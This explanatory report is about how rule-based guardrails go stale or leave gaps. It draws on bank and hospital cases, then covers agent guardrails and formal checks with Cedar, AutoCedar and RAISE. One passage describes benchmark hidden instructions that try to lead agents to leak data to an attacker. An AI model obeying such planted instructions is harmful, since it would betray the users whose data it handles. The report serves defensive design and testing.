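Banks and hospitals used rule engines long before AI agents, and three documented failures show how long a gap in the rules can last. Two banks' systems produced alerts for staff to review, and a hospital's system reminded doctors about tests. None of the three systems was an AI agent or controlled one.

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, used about 40 rules, which it called scenarios, to pick out payments that might involve money laundering. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to breaking US anti-money-laundering law, in a settlement that the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* puts at $1.8 billion. The bank accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* as accurate. According to that document, the bank added no scenarios and made no substantive changes to existing ones from at least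 2014 until late 2022. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) dates a dozen new scenarios to 2013–2015, so the standstill may have begun slightly later. (TD Bank neither admits nor denies the facts that appear only in FinCEN's order.)

In April 2017 the bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money from person to person by phone. By 2023 its customers had made about 300 million Zelle payments worth over $75 billion, or roughly $250 each. In August 2020 the bank added Zelle to two existing scenarios that it had designed for wire transfers. According to the Department of Justice, these scenarios flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days. But a customer could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in any 30 days.

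Zelle payments therefore could not reach the $10,000 threshold, so that rule could never flag them. A customer could reach $9,000, but only by using nearly the whole month's allowance in four days, because Zelle's daily limit was $2,500. FinCEN reports that the bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from the scenarios it presented to a regulator as its Zelle monitoring. The bank could truthfully tell the regulator that the scenarios covered Zelle, since they took Zelle payments as input.

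The bank kept a regularly updated list of high-risk countries, but its scenarios used a shorter list that it did not update after 2013. Internal auditors reported in 2018 that the shorter list was outdated. Until at least December 2023, it omitted the Dominican Republic and Jamaica, although employees had repeatedly found suspicious cash-machine withdrawals involving such countries. One review found that adding all the high-risk countries to the cash-machine scenarios would raise the number of alerts by more than 250%. Managers approved only changes that did not increase false alarms, so staff could remove countries from the list but not add them.

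Most of the unmonitored activity went back to limits that the bank placed on its screening from 2008 onwards. After about 2011, it did not monitor most cheques, transfers between its own accounts, or domestic payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries wages and bill payments between US banks. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the system left out 92% of all transactions, worth $18.3 trillion. That total includes many low-risk payments, so it does not measure how much laundering the bank missed. The bank set these limits deliberately but never systematically reviewed them as its business grew.

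Staff proposed monitoring domestic ACH payments in 2012, but an executive rejected the idea. Another employee raised the same gap in 2019 and 2020 without success. The Department of Justice attributes much of this failure to a policy of keeping every department's budget flat. Inaccurate records also hid the gap from people who might have acted. An internal review in 2017 correctly reported that no scenario monitored domestic ACH payments, but later reviews recorded ACH as covered because the system monitored the small international portion, and nobody tested which payments it included.

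The full size of the gap became clear when the bank prepared to replace the system. In the summer of 2023, a consultant warned that the new system would produce many more alerts, and a test over five and a half months found that it would monitor about $1 trillion more in wire transfers. Over the following months, executives received at least four presentations comparing the two systems. According to FinCEN, the bank began to reduce the risk only after a regulator learned of the gaps.

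Three laundering networks moved at least $671 million through the bank. In about 2011, the bank had switched off several monitoring scenarios for large cash transactions, intending to adjust and restore them, but it left them off until late 2022. During that time, two of the networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars in cash without triggering alerts. The drift here ran in the opposite direction, because the rule set changed while the requirement stayed the same. Stale rules were only part of the reason the laundering succeeded, since one launderer gave branch staff over $57,000 in gift cards and five employees helped another network.

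### Starling Bank's sanctions screening

British banks may not serve people whose assets the government has frozen. The Treasury publishes their names in the Consolidated List, and a bank's software compares its customers with that list. Starling Bank introduced its screening in July 2017. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which imposed a £29 million fine on Starling, explains that the software compared customers only with listed people who had British citizenship or lived in the UK. Only 39 of the 3,088 people on the list met either condition, and the restriction stayed in place for five and a half years.

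The rule was misconfigured from the start, and the fault affected more people as the bank grew. Starling had about 43,000 customers in 2017 and 3.6 million in 2023, roughly 84 times as many. Incoming payments from abroad rose from 385 in 2017 to over a million in 2023. In the formula above, the gap existed from the start and *n* grew.

Starling's schedule for checking existing customers did go out of date. It still compared them with the list only once every 14 days, as it had when it was smaller. The government aims to add new names to the list within one working day, so a newly listed person could have kept using an account for up to two weeks even if the comparison had covered everyone. Rule T2 would have the same weakness if the bank verified a payee in March and the government froze that payee's assets in June. The database would still list the payee as verified, and the guardrail would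 allow the payment.

Staff discovered the fault in January 2023, when they reviewed the whole screening process and found that it had produced no alerts about individual customers since 1 July 2022. Starling didn't track how many alerts the system produced, so nobody had noticed the number fall to zero. The bank also had no formal method for testing the screening and no record that anyone had ever tested it. Earlier alerts may have helped hide the fault, because a check against 39 names can still produce an occasional match.

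The regulator had noticed part of the problem much earlier. In March 2021 it wrote to Starling that, in practice, the bank screened customers only against listed people known to live in the UK or have links to it. Starling had accepted the risk that a listed person might move to Britain without the authorities knowing. At least some people at the bank therefore knew that the check was narrow, but they seem not to have known or asked how few names the bank was screening against.

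Starling corrected the setting in February 2023 and screened its 3.5 million active customers again, which produced about 48,000 alerts. Most such alerts are probably false, since many people share a name with someone on a list, and the FCA reports only that at least one listed person had opened an account. A separate review of nearly four million past payments found a number of potential breaches. Starling had to search years of records to find out what one setting had let through, which was possible only because it had kept them.

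### A drug code at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, can damage the thyroid gland, so an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken it for at least a year. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that this alert stopped working when the drug's internal identifier changed in another system. The medical advice and the text of the rule had not changed, but the rule still looked for the old identifier, which new records no longer contained.

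According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, the study's lead author noticed the failure by chance while demonstrating the system. The failure lasted from 2009 to February 2013, according to an analysis by ThinkReliability.

A change like this can be hard to notice even for someone who watches the number of alerts. Suppose the records of existing patients keep the old identifier and only new prescriptions get the new one. The alert keeps working for patients already on the drug. A patient who starts after the change isn't due for a reminder until a year later, so nobody misses one during the first year. After that, the number of alerts falls gradually as the earlier patients stop taking the drug. A slow fall could also mean that doctors are prescribing less amiodarone.

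The hospital had other faulty alerts. One for testing children for lead stopped after someone accidentally edited its rule. This resembles TD Bank's missing cash scenarios on a smaller scale. In a survey from the same study, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers reported similar malfunctions at their own organisations. The Brigham was therefore not unusual, though the sample is small and doesn't show what share of alerts fail.

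Later studies found the same causes elsewhere. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) classified faults from several organisations and record systems. Recurring problems included updates to codes, software upgrades and moving rules from one computing environment to another. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases involving how a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or on the skin. Rules often refer to a list of such routes instead of naming each one, so one wrong entry in the list can affect every rule that uses it. Some of the nine alerts appeared when they shouldn't have, and others failed to appear.

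### What carries over to agents

A guardrail that looks up a drug by its code will fail in the same way after a code change, whether a doctor or a language model places the order. A threshold that a new kind of payment never reaches and a list that nobody updates will likewise fail for both people and language models.

The consequences can differ depending on what each system does when no rule matches a case. An alert system does nothing, so these failures are silent. A guardrail that refuses unmatched requests will sometimes block legitimate work, which people report. The three cases are therefore closest to a guardrail that works as a deny list, or one that combines a broad permit with forbid rules.

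People provided a second check in these organisations. TD Bank's software missed much of the laundering, but branch staff could see one man repeatedly depositing large amounts of cash into other people's accounts. One branch manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL," but the bank ignored such warnings for too long. At the Brigham, a doctor could remember the thyroid test without a reminder. When an agent carries out the payments or drafts the orders, fewer employees see each case and the agent may not object, so a stale guardrail could be the only check left.

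These cases can't show how often drift occurs. They are known because regulators prosecuted or fined the banks and researchers studied the hospital, and similar faults that caused no scandal are less likely to be on public record. TD Bank's failure also had as much to do with money as with rules. Its employees found several of the gaps, but their managers declined to pay for the repairs, a problem that a tool for detecting stale rules would not have solved.

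### Rules written for one set of tools and used with another

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (October 2026) provides direct evidence about agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used AgentSpec, a guardrail that compares each tool call with hand-written rules. The rules block an action that changes something, such as sending a message, if it targets a person or account that neither the user's task nor the environment has authorised. They wrote rules for four sets of tools from AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions on which Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE. They applied each set of rules to all four sets of tools and measured the share of hidden instructions that led to an action the rules caught.

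| Rules written for | Office tools | Banking tools | Slack tools | Travel tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 6% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Banking | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slack | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Travel | 20% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

In ten of the twelve combinations where the rules and the tools didn't match, the rules caught nothing, because a rule applies only to the tools it mentions. A rule for sending a message to a Slack channel, for example, never applies to the office tool for sending email, even when an email leaks the same data to the same attacker. The lists of authorised people and accounts don't carry over either.

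The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the four sets of rules also caught very little on their own tools. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agents, which usually ignored the hidden instructions, leaving the rules nothing to catch. That may be right, but only the Slack rules' catch rate fell sharply, from 40% to zero. The travel rules even caught more on the office tools than the office rules did, perhaps because the two sets share some tools. The failure of rules to transfer is also part of the paper's case for a rival method it presents, which reads a model's internal signals.

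Moving a whole rule set to different tools is also a more drastic change than a working agent usually faces. A bank is more likely to rename one tool or add another, which would affect only the rules for that tool. But for that tool the result could be just as bad, since nothing in the experiment suggests that a rule keeps part of its effect when its tool changes. A person who knew the reason for the rule could still apply it to the changed tool.

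The same experiments point to a change of model as a cause of drift particular to agents. The researchers built their lists of authorised people and accounts from one model's behaviour on harmless tasks. When they used the lists with agents based on Llama and Mistral models, the guardrail blocked between 50% and 90% of harmless Slack tasks. The tools and tasks had not changed, but the new models went about the work differently. An organisation that replaces its agent's model therefore changes the activity that its rules govern, even if customers' requests stay the same.

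### Why a stale rule looks like a working one

The number of refusals in a guardrail's log is the product of two quantities:

> refusals = forbidden actions that the agent proposes × share of them that the rule recognises

If either quantity is zero, so is the number of refusals. Suppose R3 has refused no orders this month. The log doesn't show which of these situations the practice is in:

| | The agent proposed an overdose | The agent proposed no overdose |
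|---|---|---|
| R3 has the current drug code | One refusal | No refusals |
| R3 has an old drug code | No refusals | No refusals |

In the bottom-left cell, a patient may receive a dangerous dose while the log shows only another "allowed" entry. This is why Wright, Hickman and colleagues describe an alert's failure to appear as "particularly difficult to detect".

An organisation that has just installed a better model may even take a fall in refusals as good news, because it expects the agent to propose fewer forbidden actions. But if the pharmacy changed its drug codes in the same month, the better model and a rule that still uses the old codes would both reduce refusals, and the organisation couldn't separate their effects from the log alone.

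A rule can also go partly stale and still refuse some actions. Suppose the pharmacy changes the codes of 50 of its 1,000 drugs. R3 still refuses overdoses of the other 950, so anyone who checks its log will see recent refusals and conclude that the rule works. The number of refusals might fall by about 5%, which is well within normal monthly variation. If the 50 drugs include the most dangerous ones, the loss of safety is much larger than this small drop suggests.

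Tracking how often each rule fires can reveal a sudden stop, and dates on rules can prompt someone to review them. But a practice may rely on the tests it wrote when it introduced R3, and these can hide the problem. One test submits an order just above a drug's maximum dose and checks that R3 refuses it. If the test uses the drug's old code, R3 will find the old entry in its table and refuse the order, so the test will pass every night for years while real orders arrive under the new code. The test should instead take the code from the live drug list that the records agent uses, so that it fails when the code changes.

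## Checking a rule set for missing cases by analysis

The nightly test of R3 checks a single overdose that someone thought of. A medical practice could write thousands of such tests and still miss the order that harms a patient. Analysis instead examines the text of the rules, and can determine whether any possible request has a given property, such as matching no rule. A bank can run this analysis before its agent moves any money.

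### Completeness and consistency

A rule set is complete if every possible request matches at least one rule. It is consistent if no request matches two rules with different outcomes. Let *x* be a request, let *r*ᵢ(*x*) be true when rule *i* matches it, and let *o*ᵢ be that rule's outcome:

> Complete ⇔ for every *x*, at least one *r*ᵢ(*x*) is true
>
> Consistent ⇔ for every *x*, if *r*ᵢ(*x*) and *r*ⱼ(*x*) are both true, then *o*ᵢ = *o*ⱼ

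Completeness and consistency don't guarantee correct decisions. A single rule that allows everything has both properties. An incomplete rule set leaves some requests to the default, which may happen to decide them correctly. But nobody wrote a rule for those requests, so they are a good place to look for missed cases and wrongful refusals.

Both ideas are much older than AI agents. Programmers began to specify program logic in decision tables in the 1960s, as Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues note in *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016). Each row is a rule, with a column for each fact it tests and one for the outcome. DMN, a standard for decision tables in business software, lets the author declare a table complete and choose what happens when several rules match. The default setting permits only one matching rule per request. Another permits several if they agree on the outcome,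 which is consistency as defined above. Calvanese and colleagues expressed these declarations as logical formulas, so software can check whether they are true of the table.

Engineers of safety-critical software have studied the same questions. Leveson's *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* describes 26 formal criteria from the mid-1980s for finding missing, incorrect and ambiguous requirements in software that controls a physical process. The list later grew to more than 60. In trials on American and Japanese spacecraft systems, it helped detect important information that specifications commonly omit, and engineers have used it as a checklist. *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989) is an early report on the subject.

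Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw automated part of the search at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Their technique, described in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, checks requirements written as tables for missing cases and for cases in which the tables allow more than one result. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, an experience report on a large real specification, uses a broader definition of completeness, under which a specification is complete if it gives a response for every possible input and every possible sequence of inputs. A table that describes one request at a time can't show those sequences.

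### A table with 24 cells

Suppose a bank drafts four new rules for its payments agent. The rules use four facts: the amount, whether the customer has paid this payee before, whether the request came through the app or by phone, and whether the money stays in the country.

| Rule | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up to $1,000, known payee | Allow |
| B | Over $10,000 | Human approval |
| C | New payee, foreign destination | Hold the payment while the bank checks the payee |
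| D | Over $1,000 and up to $10,000, known payee, app | Allow |

The rules divide amounts into three bands, and each of the other three facts has two values, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of transfer. The next table shows which rules match each kind.

| Amount | Payee | App, domestic | App, foreign | Phone, domestic | Phone, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | Known | A: allow | A: allow | A: allow | A: allow |
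| Up to $1,000 | New | **No rule** | C: hold | **No rule** | C: hold |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | Known | D: allow | D: allow | **No rule** | **No rule** |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | New | **No rule** | C: hold | **No rule** | C: hold |
| Over $10,000 | Known | B: approval | B: approval | B: approval | B: approval |
| Over $10,000 | New | B: approval | **B and C** | B: approval | **B and C** |

Rule A covers four cells, B eight, C six and D two. That makes 20, but B and C share two cells, so the rules cover 18 and leave six undecided. Each rule looks sensible by itself, and someone reading them in a list could easily miss that none covers a first payment of up to $10,000 to a domestic payee.

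The default decides the six cells, and each possible default causes a different problem:

| Undecided transfers | Default: allow | Default: deny | Default: escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 to a new domestic payee, by app or phone (2 cells) | A fraudster can collect $900 from a deceived customer | The customer can't pay a new plumber $80 | An employee reviews the $80 payment |
| $1,000 to $10,000 to a new domestic payee, by app or phone (2 cells) | The fraudster can collect $9,000 | The customer can't pay a new landlord's $3,000 deposit | An employee reviews the deposit |
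| $1,000 to $10,000 to a known payee by phone, domestic or foreign (2 cells) | An impostor can phone and send $9,000 to an accomplice whom the customer has paid before | A customer without the app can't pay $1,500 in rent | An employee reviews the rent every month |

With refusal as the default, the bank would also, oddly, refuse to send $80 to a new plumber but consider sending the same plumber $12,000, because rule B refers the larger payment to an employee. No single default suits all six cells, which is a reason to write rules for them before choosing a default for any remaining cases.

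In the two cells that B and C share, the outcome depends on how the guardrail combines rules. If it applies the first matching rule and B comes first, an employee can approve a $50,000 transfer to a new foreign payee and the money leaves at once, without the payee check. If C comes first, the bank checks the payee but nobody has to approve the amount. The bank may well want both. In Cedar, both rules would be forbid policies, so the engine would refuse the transfer regardless of their order, but the surrounding software would still need a way to determine whether to request an approval, start a payee check or do both.

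Two new rules would cover all six empty cells. One would apply to transfers of up to $10,000 to new domestic payees (four cells), and the other to phone transfers in the middle band to known payees (two cells). Calvanese and colleagues wrote an algorithm that combines empty cells in this way. It treats each fact as a dimension and each rule as a box in that space, then moves through one dimension at a time and records the regions that no box covers. It merges neighbouring regions if they differ in only one dimension.

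To test the speed, they trained a model on data from about 235,000 loans and turned the model into nine decision tables. They narrowed a condition in a tenth of the rules to create gaps. Finding the gaps took 0.16 seconds in a table with 499 rules and three columns, and 18 seconds in one with 1,496 rules and seven columns. Since the gaps were artificial, these results don't measure how many gaps a bank's real lending tables contain.

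### Asking a solver for an undecided request

Filling in cells by hand soon becomes impractical. Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million cells. The bands can also hide mistakes, because they assume that every rule divides the amounts in the same places. A solver avoids both problems by working with the conditions themselves. Let *a* be the amount, and let *known*, *app* and *foreign* each be true or false:

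> A: *a* ≤ 1,000 and *known*
>
> B: *a* > 10,000
>
> C: not *known* and *foreign*
>
> D: 1,000 < *a* ≤ 10,000 and *known* and *app*
>
> The task is to find a request with *a* > 0 for which A, B, C and D are all false.

The solver does not try one amount after another. It reasons from the inequalities, roughly as a person would:

1. B is false, so the amount is at most $10,000.
2. If the payee is new, A and D are false already. C is false only if the destination is domestic. Every transfer of up to $10,000 to a new domestic payee is therefore undecided.
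3. If the payee is known, C is false already. A is false only if the amount is over $1,000, and D is then false only if the request came by phone. Every such phone transfer is also undecided.

These are the same two missing rules, without any bands. In practice, the solver returns a single example, such as a transfer of $50 to a new domestic payee through the app. The developer writes a rule for that case and runs the solver again. When the solver finds that no uncovered request exists, this proves that the rules are complete for every amount.

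To find the conflict between B and C, the bank runs a second query for a request that matches both. The solver might return a request to pay $10,001 to a new foreign payee. Only pairs with different outcomes need this check, so the bank can skip the pair A and D.

Suppose the programmer writes rule A with "less than $1,000" instead of "up to $1,000". A transfer of exactly $1,000 to a known payee through the app now matches neither A nor D. Someone filling in the table from the written policy would still mark that cell as covered, but the solver would return *a* = 1,000. To do this, the software must be able to compare numbers. A simpler checker that treats "up to $1,000" and "over $10,000" as unrelated facts would warn that A and B conflict on a transfer that is both, which is impossible. Staff who receive many such warnings may miss the real ones.

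### What Cedar's analysis can answer

Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that software can always translate its rules into a formula for which the solver reaches a definite answer. If the solver finds that a property holds, it holds for every possible request, and if the solver reports a violation, at least one real violation exists. In their experiments, translating and answering a question took an average of 75.1 milliseconds. One tradeoff of this design is that the language is limited and has no general loops.

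Let Allowed(*P*) be the set of requests that a rule set *P* allows. Cedar's analysis can answer three basic questions about such sets:

| Question | In symbols | Use for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Emptiness | Allowed(*P*) = ∅ | Does this permit ever allow a transfer? |
| Inclusion | Allowed(*P*) ⊆ Allowed(*Q*) | Do the rules allow transfers only from accounts that aren't frozen? |
| Equivalence | Allowed(*P*) = Allowed(*Q*) | Do the rewritten rules allow exactly what the old ones did? |

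When inclusion or equivalence fails, the solver can supply a counterexample, which is a specific request that shows the difference.

This list omits completeness because Cedar decides every request, refusing any that no permit matches. A developer can still check for completeness by copying rules A to D into a separate file, writing all four as permits whatever their real outcomes, and comparing that file with a rule that permits everything. If the two are not equivalent, the counterexample is a transfer that none of the four rules covers.

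Inclusion is more useful for finding missed cases. Earlier, T1, T2 and T3 allowed a $4,000 transfer from an account that a court had frozen. If the bank writes a policy *Q* that permits transfers only from accounts that aren't frozen, the solver will find that the agent's rules are not included in *Q* and can return a transfer from a frozen account as an example. This works only if the data has a field for frozen accounts and somebody thinks to write *Q*.

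Missing data can also hide a gap. Suppose the practice writes R6 in Cedar, with a daily paracetamol limit of 2 g for patients of 40 kg or less and 4 g for heavier ones. The two limits cover every weight, but some records contain no weight. The engine ignores a rule that fails with an error, as Disselkoen and colleagues explain, so if R6 reads a missing weight, the order goes through at any dose. Cedar's validator would reject this version because a rule must check that an optional field exists before reading it. Adding "if the record has a weight" removes the error, but the order still goes through because R6 then doesn't apply to patients without a recorded weight. The practice would find this gap by checking that no paracetamol order can pass without a recorded weight.

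### Vacuous rules and blocked work

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a free tool that looks for vacuous permits, which match no request, as well as other permits without effect and actions that nobody can carry out:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| A permit's conditions contradict each other | It allows transfers that are both under $1,000 and over $10,000 |
| Another permit already allows everything this one does | A permit for transfers of up to $500 to known payees, alongside rule A |
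| A forbid blocks everything the permit allows | The fraud team may move money out of frozen accounts, but another rule forbids this for everyone |
| The rules refuse every request for some action | Developers renamed the transfer tool, and no permit mentions the new name |

The first three checks concern permits. A vacuous forbid is more dangerous than a vacuous permit, because it leaves an action unprotected while the rule set appears to cover it. A developer can find one by rewriting the forbid as a permit and using the emptiness query to check whether that permit would allow anything.

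Such a query considers every request that the data format allows, including many that never occur. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found a rule that was vacuous because of the data. One of their policies restricts "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the data are unregistered. All three language models turned that sentence into a prohibition that matched nothing. The researchers detected this by checking the actual people and documents. A solver given only the data format would have missed it, since the format allows a registered private receiver.

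The drug code in R3 has the same problem. The solver does not report a rule that tests for an old code as vacuous, because the field can hold any text. The practice also has to check the rule against its current drug list.

A rule set that refuses everything passes every check for forbidden actions, so the practice also needs to confirm that legitimate work can still get through. In the Cedar rules that Mondl and colleagues published, two rules together blocked any test order that stated a priority when the user had not asked for urgency. AWS's check for actions that nobody can carry out would not have flagged this, because an order with no priority could still pass. Checking that at least one order marked "routine" could pass would have revealed the problem.

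AutoCedar and RAISE, two systems from Stevens Institute of Technology, combine both kinds of check. A *ceiling* limits what the rules may allow, a *floor* lists requests that they must allow, and a *liveness* check demands that at least one request from some group can pass:

| Check | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling *C* | Allowed(*P*) ⊆ Allowed(*C*) | No transfer leaves a frozen account |
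| Floor *F* | Allowed(*F*) ⊆ Allowed(*P*) | Every transfer of up to $1,000 between a customer's own accounts goes through |
| Liveness *L* | Allowed(*P*) and Allowed(*L*) have a request in common | At least one transfer over $10,000 can go through after approval |

Each check applies to one kind of action, such as transfers. The liveness check is the weakest of the three, but it is useful when staff know that some large transfers must be possible and can't yet say which ones.

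### AutoCedar: agreeing on the target before writing rules

Someone has to produce these ceilings and floors. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, derive them from a policy document before a language model writes any rules. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves each piece:

1. The model proposes the vocabulary, meaning the actions and facts that the rules can use.
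2. It sorts the sentences. Each one either describes a way in which an action is allowed or restricts all the ways.
3. It translates each sentence into a short condition. The solver rejects any condition that matches no request or every request, and the reviewer compares the others with the original sentences.
4. Ordinary software combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings.
5. The model writes the rules, and the solver checks them. After a failure, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen the rules and, where possible, sees a request that they decided wrongly. By default it has 20 attempts.

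In the paper's example, a musician shares an album online. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy, the solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track.

In the second step, if the document doesn't say whether its list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to say. If the list is complete, the finished rules must refuse everything else. If it isn't, the rules may allow or refuse unlisted requests as long as they respect the stated restrictions. The bank would face this question with rules A to D, and answering it would settle the six empty cells deliberately instead of leaving them to the default.

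The first test used 221 tasks, each with its own data format, ceilings and floors. With either of two models, AutoCedar produced rules that passed every check on all 221 tasks, at an average cost of less than five cents per task. On 100 of these tasks, the researchers varied the information the model received. The model succeeded on 85 tasks with a single attempt and no checks, on 94 with repeated attempts and the solver's plain output, and on all 100 with AutoCedar's full feedback.

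These figures show that a model can reach a fixed target. The harder question is whether AutoCedar sets the right target. For 200 other cases, the researchers had a reference policy that AutoCedar never saw:

| Result on 200 cases | AutoCedar | Same model writing rules directly |
|---|---|---|
| Allows exactly the same requests as the reference | 178 (89%) | 132 (66%) |
| Finished, but differs from the reference | 19 | 68 |
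| Did not finish | 3 | 0 |

All 19 of AutoCedar's wrong policies had passed the solver's checks against their own ceilings and floors, so the errors were in the ceilings and floors themselves. In 17 of the 19, a floor required the rules to allow something that the reference refuses, so most of the remaining errors were missed cases.

Vatsa and colleagues also tested 316 requests based on requirements for a healthcare system, a university and a conference. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of them, and its rules decided 268 of those correctly. With direct generation, the vocabulary could express 253, but the rules decided only 109 correctly. The improvement is large, but real documents may be harder than the 200 reference cases, because a model wrote the text of those cases from structured specifications. The paper also does not show how well people would do as reviewers, since its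 study asked 14 readers to compare finished policies.

### RAISE: training a model on failed checks

AutoCedar needs the solver and several model calls for every policy. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) asked whether a small model could learn to write correct rules on the first attempt. They built 5,800 scenarios from 44 domains. Each scenario has a written requirement and a set of checks that AutoCedar generated.

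In one scenario, a finance manager can make payments only during business hours. The invoice also needs approval, unless the request comes from the corporate network. A model might write this exemption as a separate permit, which would let a manager on the network issue payments at midnight. The ceiling check catches this error and returns an example of a payment made from the corporate network outside business hours. If the model's rules instead block an unapproved invoice from the network during business hours, a floor check fails. If they block every request, the liveness check fails as well.

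Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to reproduce correct policies. In the second, it makes eight attempts at each new scenario and the solver marks each one pass or fail. The model learns from the difference between good and bad attempts, so it learns nothing from these marks if all eight fail. When that happens in RAISE-OC, the most successful version, the software selects up to four of the checks that failed most often and has the model try again with a description of one of them and, where available, a counterexample. The software also adjusts the training so that the model learns to succeed without these hints.

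| Model | Policies that passed every check (375 test scenarios) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no extra training | 30.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no extra training | 33.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, after the first stage | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after both stages | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, a larger open model, after both stages | 48.0% |

The two commercial models wrote valid Cedar in at least 97% of cases, so a check for valid code would have passed nearly all their wrong policies. The small models were trained on scenarios from the same 44 domains, with checks from the same software, and may have learned how that software interprets ambiguous sentences, so the commercial models' low scores don't prove that they reason worse. The two trained models scored 43% and 52% on the 221 tasks from the AutoCedar paper, which the team had built separately, but the researchers did not test the commercial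 models on them.

Even at the best score in the table, more than half the policies failed at least one check, so the checks should be run before anyone installs such a model's rules. Showing the model its mistakes helped more than the second stage of training. After only the first stage, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 42.9% to 64.0% when it was given a description of the failed checks with counterexamples. Telling it only that it had failed added two points.

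Training on one organisation's rules was more successful. Zhou and colleagues invented an organisation with six actions and trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,024 of its requirements. The model then wrote correct policies for 243 of 256 new combinations of rules (95%), compared with 7.8% before training. A bank whose tools and data rarely change might achieve something similar if it could supply about a thousand examples with correct checks. The researchers acknowledge that the solver can't establish whether the checks match the requirements, and that they reviewed only a sample to assess this.

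### Complete rules that still miss cases

The bank could make rules A to D complete by adding a fifth rule that refuses every other request. The solver would then confirm that every request matches a rule, but the new landlord still wouldn't get the deposit. A fifth rule that allows every other request would pass the same check. The bank should therefore test the rules for completeness before it adds a default rule.

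Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati show how many requests a rule set can leave to its default. They used an algorithm to derive permit rules from three access policies. With refusal as the default, the rules decided every request and reproduced the policies' permissions fairly well. Without the default, the rules matched only between 2% and 5% of possible requests. Most of the others probably should be refused, since the largest of the three policies permits only about 5% of requests. But a completeness check that includes the default can't separate those refusals from unintended ones.

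A more basic limit is the choice of facts that the rules can use. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) uses Cedar in a guardrail between agents and company data. The paper points out that Cedar's analysis can find conflicts, ineffective rules and complete denials, but can't check whether the rules match what the organisation intended. AutoCedar has the same limit earlier, when its vocabulary is chosen. If the vocabulary records that someone is a band member but not which band they belong to, members of any band can download the album. No later check detects this, because the checks use the same vocabulary. AutoCedar also creates no checks for actions that the document never mentions.

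Even if the bank wrote good rules for all six empty cells and settled the conflict between B and C, the two $6,000 transfers from the earlier example would still go through. If the customer sends them by app to a known payee, both fall in a cell covered by rule D, which allows them although together they exceed $10,000. The table has no column for the daily total, so the solver would still prove the rules complete.

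Adding the column doesn't make the solver report a gap either. Each cell for amounts up to $10,000 splits into two, one for days when the total stays within the limit and one for days when it doesn't. Rule D has no condition on the total, so it matches both, and every cell still has a rule. The new column helps only if someone notices that "allow" is wrong for the over-limit cells, or writes the daily limit as a ceiling so that the solver can return the second $6,000 transfer as a counterexample.

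## Finding missing rules by testing and from logs

A solver can prove that every request matches a rule, but it works only with the facts that someone has put into the data format. Running the system can reveal what nobody put there, such as the ways customers phrase their requests, the other routes an agent can take to the same result, and the claims it accepts without checking. Four kinds of method make use of this:

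| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario tests | Situations with a known right answer | Submit each one and compare the decision with the answer | Harmful actions that get through | Situations nobody thought of |
| Mutation and fuzzing | Existing rules | Damage a rule, or vary the requests, and see what changes | Untested rules and unguarded routes | Requirements that no rule mentions |
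| Log audits | Records of past sessions | Check whether the agent looked up the facts it relied on | Claims taken on trust | Steps that left no record |
| Sampling and alarms | Allowed actions; counts for each rule | Review a sample and watch for sudden changes | Limits set too high and rules that have stopped working | Facts that the reviewer doesn't have either |

### Simulated orders in hospitals

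Hospitals were testing their prescribing software with simulated orders long before AI agents existed. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, runs the best-known test. Staff enter fictional patients into the hospital's own system and then place orders that would be dangerous for a real patient, such as a drug the patient is allergic to. The score is the share of these orders that the software blocks or warns the prescriber about.

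*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed test results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018, so the average system still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. Scores for basic checks, such as allergies and interactions between two drugs, rose from 70% to 86%. Scores for more advanced checks, such as whether a drug suits the patient's laboratory results or diagnosis, rose from 30% to only 46%. Hospitals may have improved since 2018.

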